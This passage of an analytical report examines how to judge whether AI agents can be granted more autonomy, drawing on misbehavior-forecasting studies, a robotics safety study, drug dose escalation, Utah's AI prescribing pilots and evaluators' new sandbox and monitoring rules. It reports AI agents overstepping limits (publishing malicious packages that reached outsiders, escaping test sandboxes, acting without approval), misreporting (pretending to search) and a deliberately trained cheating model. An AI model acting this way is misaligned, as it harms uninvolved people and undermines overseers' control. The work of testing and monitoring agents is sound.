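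More runs in one setting also cannot establish the violation rate in another. GPT-5.6 Luna's 48 clean runs in the persistence experiment were consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 6%, but that limit applied only to the conditions of those runs. With the other harness, its rate was 27%.

### Forecasting rare behavior

Many requests that appear safe in one attempt have a small chance of producing a harmful output if repeated. Jones and colleagues get more information from a small test by estimating this chance, p, for each request instead of recording one pass or fail. They then study the requests where p is highest.

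The method assumes that each time the number of requests grows tenfold, −ln(p) for the riskiest request shrinks by a roughly constant factor, where p is the chance that the request produces the behavior. Suppose that chance is 0.1% for the riskiest request in 100 and 1% for the riskiest in 1,000. Then −ln(p) falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If the pattern continues, it falls to 3.1 for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 2.0 for the riskiest in 100,000, which correspond to chances of about 5% and 13%. A test of 1,000 requests might produce no bad outputs and still reveal this trend.

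Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. These questions are closer to agents' misbehavior, but the models only chose answers and took no actions.

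The method predicts what happens when there are more requests of the same kind. It assumes that the test and the later use draw their requests from the same source, so it can address the shortage of runs but none of the other three premises. It might help Nadia use a month at setting three to predict a year at that setting, but it would not help her predict behavior at setting four.

Williams and colleagues reduce the difference between tests and real use by replaying real conversations. They take users' conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next response. Graders count each kind of misbehavior in these responses to forecast how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, the same graders examine real conversations with it to check the forecasts. The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations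 from four releases.

Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Among kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a traditional test built from difficult prompts. This comparison covers only the kinds of prohibited content that the traditional test measures, and across everything the researchers tracked, the replays were right 84% of the time.

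The correlation of 0.91 partly reflects the fact that kinds of misbehavior that were common before a release often stay common afterward. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall as using the replays. The replays were most useful where rates changed. They also produced one large error, predicting that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the replay software and the real product.

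Agents are harder to replay because each action changes what happens next. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tool results for about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex. At first, a judge model given a real record and a simulated one could easily tell which was real. When the simulating model also had the original record, a matching copy of the code and other aids, the judge did no better than chance.

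Even accurate replays of past use may not predict behavior at a higher autonomy setting. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not apply to sudden changes in what a model can do, such as new tools. Old conversations may not include the opportunities that a new tool creates. Replays can also miss rare failures, since one that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million.

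### No study covers the whole range

The most direct test of the inference would run the same models on the same tasks at every setting, from giving advice to working unattended with broad permissions. No published study appears to do this. *The A-R Behavioral Space* varies only how the agent plans and keeps its permissions fixed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compares the forms that failures take in low-autonomy and high-autonomy cases among 695 public incidents. It draws no conclusions from the number of cases at each level because those counts reflect only what people reported.

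*SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a robotics study, is the closest match. It tested six models on eleven laboratory and household tasks, each with a harmless instruction and a hidden hazard. In one, someone asks a robot to move a knife, but the only free surface is a child's toy box. Each task has six versions that contain the same information about the hazard. In the simplest, the model reads a description and says what an imagined robot should do. In the most realistic, it controls a simulated robot arm step by step. If the model declines, a scripted operator objects up to three times.

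| Model | Unsafe actions when giving advice | Unsafe actions when controlling the arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |
| All six models | 14% | 47% |

The other three models showed no measurable increase. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra stayed at or below 10% in every version, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% with no trend. On the advice version alone, DeepSeek was as safe as the GPT models.

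Every version contains the same hazard and the same information, so neither explains the rise. Failure to notice the hazard explains only part of it, since models had pointed it out before acting in 73% of all unsafe runs and in 55% of the unsafe runs where they controlled a robot step by step. In runs where they first declined, models later gave in to the operator 22% of the time in the step-by-step versions, compared with 10% when giving advice. So even when the premise of equal temptations is nominally met, an agent can behave differently because it is acting instead of advising.

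*SayDo* changes how a model interacts with the world, not its permissions or how long it works unattended. It has only eleven tasks, so Alt treats the results for individual models as hypotheses. It also scores advice and actions differently, using a model to judge the advice and the simulator's records to determine what the robot did.

### What does carry over

Tests at low autonomy can still be useful, despite the evidence against simply inferring behavior at high autonomy from them. Models that are riskier on one test can also be riskier on a similar one. Four Claude models took both Anthropic's capture-the-flag test and the similar test by Järviniemi and colleagues.

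| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful act | Järviniemi and colleagues: tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Mythos 5 misbehaved most often in both tests, followed by Opus 4.8, and the other two models were nearly tied in each. With only four models, rankings would agree this closely by chance about one time in six. The rates differ widely between the tests, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of acts and used a model that tried to draw out misbehavior. A company could use either test to identify Mythos 5 as the riskiest of the four, but not to predict how often it would misbehave.

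A simulation can also detect a known problem in a model's training. Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack and tested its released models on it. None of them attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks attacked in 38% of runs.

Bad results at a low setting may be more informative than good ones. In *SayDo*, Qwen3.8-27B was the least safe model in every version, so its 42% rate when giving advice was a useful warning about what it would do with a robot arm. DeepSeek's 2% rate gave no such warning. If Nadia's agent had deleted mail against her instructions at setting three, she would have good reason not to move it to setting four. Its record is clean, but that is weaker evidence for moving it.

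## Rules for granting more autonomy

A clean record at one setting is weak evidence about the next, but Nadia still has to decide whether to move her agent up. If she never does, she will keep doing work the agent might have done safely. She needs to know how much evidence is enough, who should judge it, and what would make her withdraw the new permission. Doctors who first test new drugs in people face a similar decision and have long had formal rules for it.

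### Dose escalation in medicine

When doctors first test a cancer drug on people, they do not know how much of it patients can tolerate. They start with a low dose and raise it in steps, a procedure called dose escalation. Before the trial, they define which side effects are serious enough to count against a dose. The traditional procedure is the 3+3 rule:

1. Three patients receive the dose. If none of them has a serious event, the next patients receive a higher dose.
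2. If one of the three has a serious event, three more patients receive the same dose. The dose rises only if none of these three has one.
3. If two or more patients at a dose have a serious event, the dose does not rise.

Suppose the true rate of serious events at some dose is 10%. The chance that the first three patients all avoid one is 0.9³, or 72.9%. The chance that exactly one of them has an event is 3 × 0.1 × 0.9², or 24.3%, and the next three then avoid one with probability 72.9%. The dose therefore rises with probability

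0.729 + 0.243 × 0.729 = 0.906

or about 91%. The same calculation for other rates shows what the rule can detect.

| True rate of serious events | Chance that the dose rises |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 90.6% |
| 30% | 49.4% |
| 50% | 17.2% |

This is acceptable in cancer trials because a patient with advanced cancer may reasonably accept a 10% risk of a serious side effect, and the rule mainly has to stop doses that harm a third of patients or more. An office would not accept an agent that permanently deletes a contract in one run out of ten, but a rule that gives agents more freedom after three good runs would promote such an agent about 73% of the time.

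The useful parts of the procedure are its small steps and the limits that doctors set in advance. Agents should go through many more trials.

### Where agents differ from drugs

Drug trials are small partly because every dose puts a person at risk, but Nadia can run her agent hundreds of times on copies of her mailbox for little more than the cost of the computing. If its true violation rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no violations in 30 independent runs would be only 4%. By the rule of three, 300 clean runs would make a rate above about 1% unlikely, provided the runs cover different tasks.

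Requiring a perfect record can also exclude agents that rarely commit violations. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.1% would fail a test of 300 runs about 26% of the time. An evaluator could instead use 475 runs and allow one violation. This test would be no more likely to pass an agent with a 1% rate, but it would fail the agent with the 0.1% rate only about 8% of the time. The evaluator might still allow no violations of the most severe kinds.

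Drug trials and agent tests also differ in who can be harmed. A patient who reacts badly to a drug is usually the only person harmed, and she agreed to take part. When an agent in one of Anthropic's tests published a malicious package, the package reached 15 computers whose owners had not agreed to take part. An evaluator therefore has to limit how far the damage from a single run can spread, as well as how many runs go wrong.

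An agent may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. If every run looks like a test, thousands more only give a more precise estimate of how the agent behaves in tests. So some of the evidence has to come from real work, at a stage where people can still catch mistakes.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that a third-party governing body judge the evidence and issue autonomy certificates to developers. Each certificate would describe how an agent behaves, so that other developers and agents can predict what it will do. For example, an engineer connecting a scheduling agent to an email agent could check whether the email agent stops for approval before sending anything.

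Feng and colleagues define a user as any person or AI that makes the initial request, so an agent at the "approver" level might get its approvals from another agent, with no person involved. To avoid misleading buyers, a certificate would need to specify who gives the approvals.

Assisted evaluation, a proposed method for measuring an agent's autonomy level, could support a decision to grant more autonomy, but it measures only task success. The certifier should also set a maximum violation rate and require the agent to meet both standards in the same runs. Those runs would have to use the permissions the buyer intends to grant.

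A certificate should lapse when the developer changes the model, the harness or the tools, since the earlier runs tested a different agent. The certifier should also revoke it if the agent acts above its certified level, for example by taking a consequential action without the required approval. The developer holds the information needed to check both conditions, so the certifier would need access to logs and notice of every update.

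### Accountability as a limit

In Zheng and colleagues' scheme for ExxonMobil, an agent's allowed level must not exceed the accountability the organization is prepared to accept. They compare this to employment, where a person may be able to do a task but still need approval first. Because the scheme rates ability and permission separately, a company can lower an agent's level after an incident without reassessing what the agent can do. Zheng and colleagues expect most systems to stay at levels A1 to A3.

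The scheme relies on the company's existing risk questionnaires to decide whether a risk is acceptable. To turn the scheme into a test, reviewers would have to look for the kind of failure that matters at each level. At A3, where people supervise the agent, reviewers could have it make harmful changes to a copy of the system and time how long the staff take to notice and undo them. At A4, nobody supervises the individual steps, and Zheng and colleagues expect failures to come more often from badly specified goals and limits. A suitable test could give the agent tasks that it cannot finish without crossing one of those limits.

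The company should lower the agent's level of autonomy if staff can no longer undo its mistakes, if an incident costs more than the company had agreed to bear, or if the person responsible for the agent leaves and nobody takes over.

A company's acceptance of accountability is not evidence that its agent is safe. A reckless company could accept a great deal of accountability, and a small one could go bankrupt before paying for the damage. A company also cannot consent on behalf of the strangers its agent might harm. A rule that ties autonomy to accountability is most useful as a ceiling on autonomy, combined with a separate limit on the violation rate.

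### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is raising a medical AI system's autonomy in stages. Under a one-year pilot that ends on October 5, 2027, a system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can only choose among preapproved treatments, based on images of the patient's face and structured clinical data, and cannot prescribe oral medication or treat severe acne.

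*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. In the first stage, which covers the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second, the system issues prescriptions without prior approval, and a physician reviews them daily. In the third, a physician reviews a weekly sample. The treatments on offer stay the same while the review loosens, so the pilot comes close to relaxing one limit at a time.

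The table shows what each stage could detect if every patient gets one prescription, errors are independent, and the physician notices every error in the prescriptions she reviews. It also assumes the second stage covers patients 101 to 500. If that stage instead covers 500 additional patients, the detectable error rate falls from about 0.75% to 0.6%. The weekly sample of 20 is invented.

| Stage | Prescriptions reviewed | Error rate with a 95% chance of appearing at least once | Chance of seeing an error if the rate is 1% | Chance if the rate is 0.1% |
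|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approval beforehand | 100 | 3% | 63% | 10% |
| 2. Daily review afterward | 400 | 0.75% | 98% | 33% |
| 3. Weekly sample, one week | 20 | 14% | 18% | 2% |
| 3. Weekly sample, 40 weeks | 800 | 0.4% | 99.97% | 55% |

The first stage gives patients the most protection, because the physician can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it. But its 100 cases are too few to measure a low error rate. A system that made a serious error for one patient in a hundred would still have a 37% chance of completing the first stage without one.

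The third stage can detect a low error rate, but many patients may receive a bad prescription first. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a week and 1% are wrong. A weekly sample of 20 prescriptions would contain an error in about 18% of weeks, so finding the first error would take five or six weeks on average. By then, patients would have received about 55 wrong prescriptions.

All of these figures are weaker if the physician misses errors. If the physician notices only half of them, a first stage with no detected errors is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6%. Most of the professional testers in Anthropic's approval study missed an obviously dangerous command, though a physician responsible for a real patient has more reason to be careful.

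Utah also needs to decide which errors count. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. At a 4% disagreement rate, the chance of no disagreements across 100 patients would be less than 2%. A rule that required complete agreement would almost always block the system, so a workable rule has to distinguish differences of opinion from dangerous mistakes.

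Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, makes this separation. According to Healthesystems, a physician reviews renewals before they are issued for the first 250 patients, after they are issued for the next 1,000, and then monthly. If reviewers caught every error, the first two phases would probably detect error rates as low as 1.2% and 0.3%, respectively. After about three months, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated its system's disagreements with clinicians as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Those ratings would be stronger evidence if they came from someone outside the company.

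### Who can stop a pilot?

Nolla's contract with Utah resembles the accountability rule. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating its system. It also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability in its terms of service for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. Unlike a company that reviews its own agents, Nolla needed the state's permission.

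The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets terms for withdrawing that permission. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the Office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. Without an adequate plan, the agreement becomes void. Either party can also end it at any time, for any reason.

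Utah's medical licensing board, whose members had the most clinical expertise, could object to the Doctronic pilot but not revoke its permission to operate. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board sent a letter on April 20, 2026, strongly recommending that the pilot be suspended. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Federal regulators may also have authority over such systems. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, notes that Utah can waive only its own laws and asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review.

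A draft state law from November 24 would require "meaningful review" to include a licensed provider evaluating the AI's output for each patient before the patient receives it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Only the first stage of Nolla's pilot would meet that definition. Reviews in the later stages can improve decisions for future patients, but they come too late to prevent a mistake in the case under review.

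### New rules for testing agents

After the incidents of summer 2026, the organizations that test agents changed how they grant access. AISI used to give agents open internet access by default in its cyber tests. Its staff must now justify that access for each evaluation, and it is building finer controls into the simulated networks. AISI concluded that the risk had been acceptable with earlier models but that it had not reassessed that risk quickly enough as models improved. An expiry date on each grant of access would force that reassessment.

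AISI is also introducing live monitoring that can block an action. In July, its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic three days after the first unsanctioned actions. Staff then stopped every run within an hour, so most of the delay was in detecting the problem.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it began reviewing its records. Before resuming them, Anthropic built a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asked outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules:

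- Cyber evaluations run without internet access by default, and testers verify this before each evaluation.
- Testers first have the model try to escape the sandbox, under close supervision and without an internet connection.
- They confirm that the task has a solution.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are in scope. It tells the agent not to use the internet instead of claiming that there is no connection.
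- A live monitor ends any run that goes out of scope.

These rules address specific failures from the summer, including impossible tasks and false statements in prompts. They cover only cyber evaluations, but the false police tip showed that agents could also affect outsiders during other work. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pauses the activity if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. This protects against unanswered alerts, but it might not have stopped the events that led to the Hugging Face attack, because staff responded to the June 27 alert and decided the test could continue. A stricter rule would pause the test first and require someone outside the testing team to approve a restart.

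### Can simulated access replace the real thing?

The main objection to tighter limits is that they make tests less realistic. AISI allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. A model that cannot download a common hacking tool may look less dangerous than it is. Tight limits can also give an agent more evidence that it is being tested.

Simulated access can replace some of this realism. When Anthropic tested the model it had deliberately trained to cheat, another language model wrote the result of every tool call, so the agent's attacks put no real system at risk. This method can expose a strong tendency to misbehave, but might not expose a weaker one in a more cautious or suspicious agent.

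To test ability, evaluators could supply local copies of the tools and web pages an attacker would need. They would have to block internet access through the service that provides these copies, because OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service meant only for installing packages. Even then, a simulation would be a poor guide to how far harm would spread among real people.

Some evaluations may still need the live internet. Anthropic may allow this in outside tests of its unreleased models, and works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop out-of-scope actions. They could first measure that reliability by planting such actions in offline runs and counting how many the monitor stops in time. If it stopped all of 300 varied examples, its miss rate on similar actions would probably be below 1%. One miss on an action that could harm an outsider would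 be a good reason to keep the test offline.
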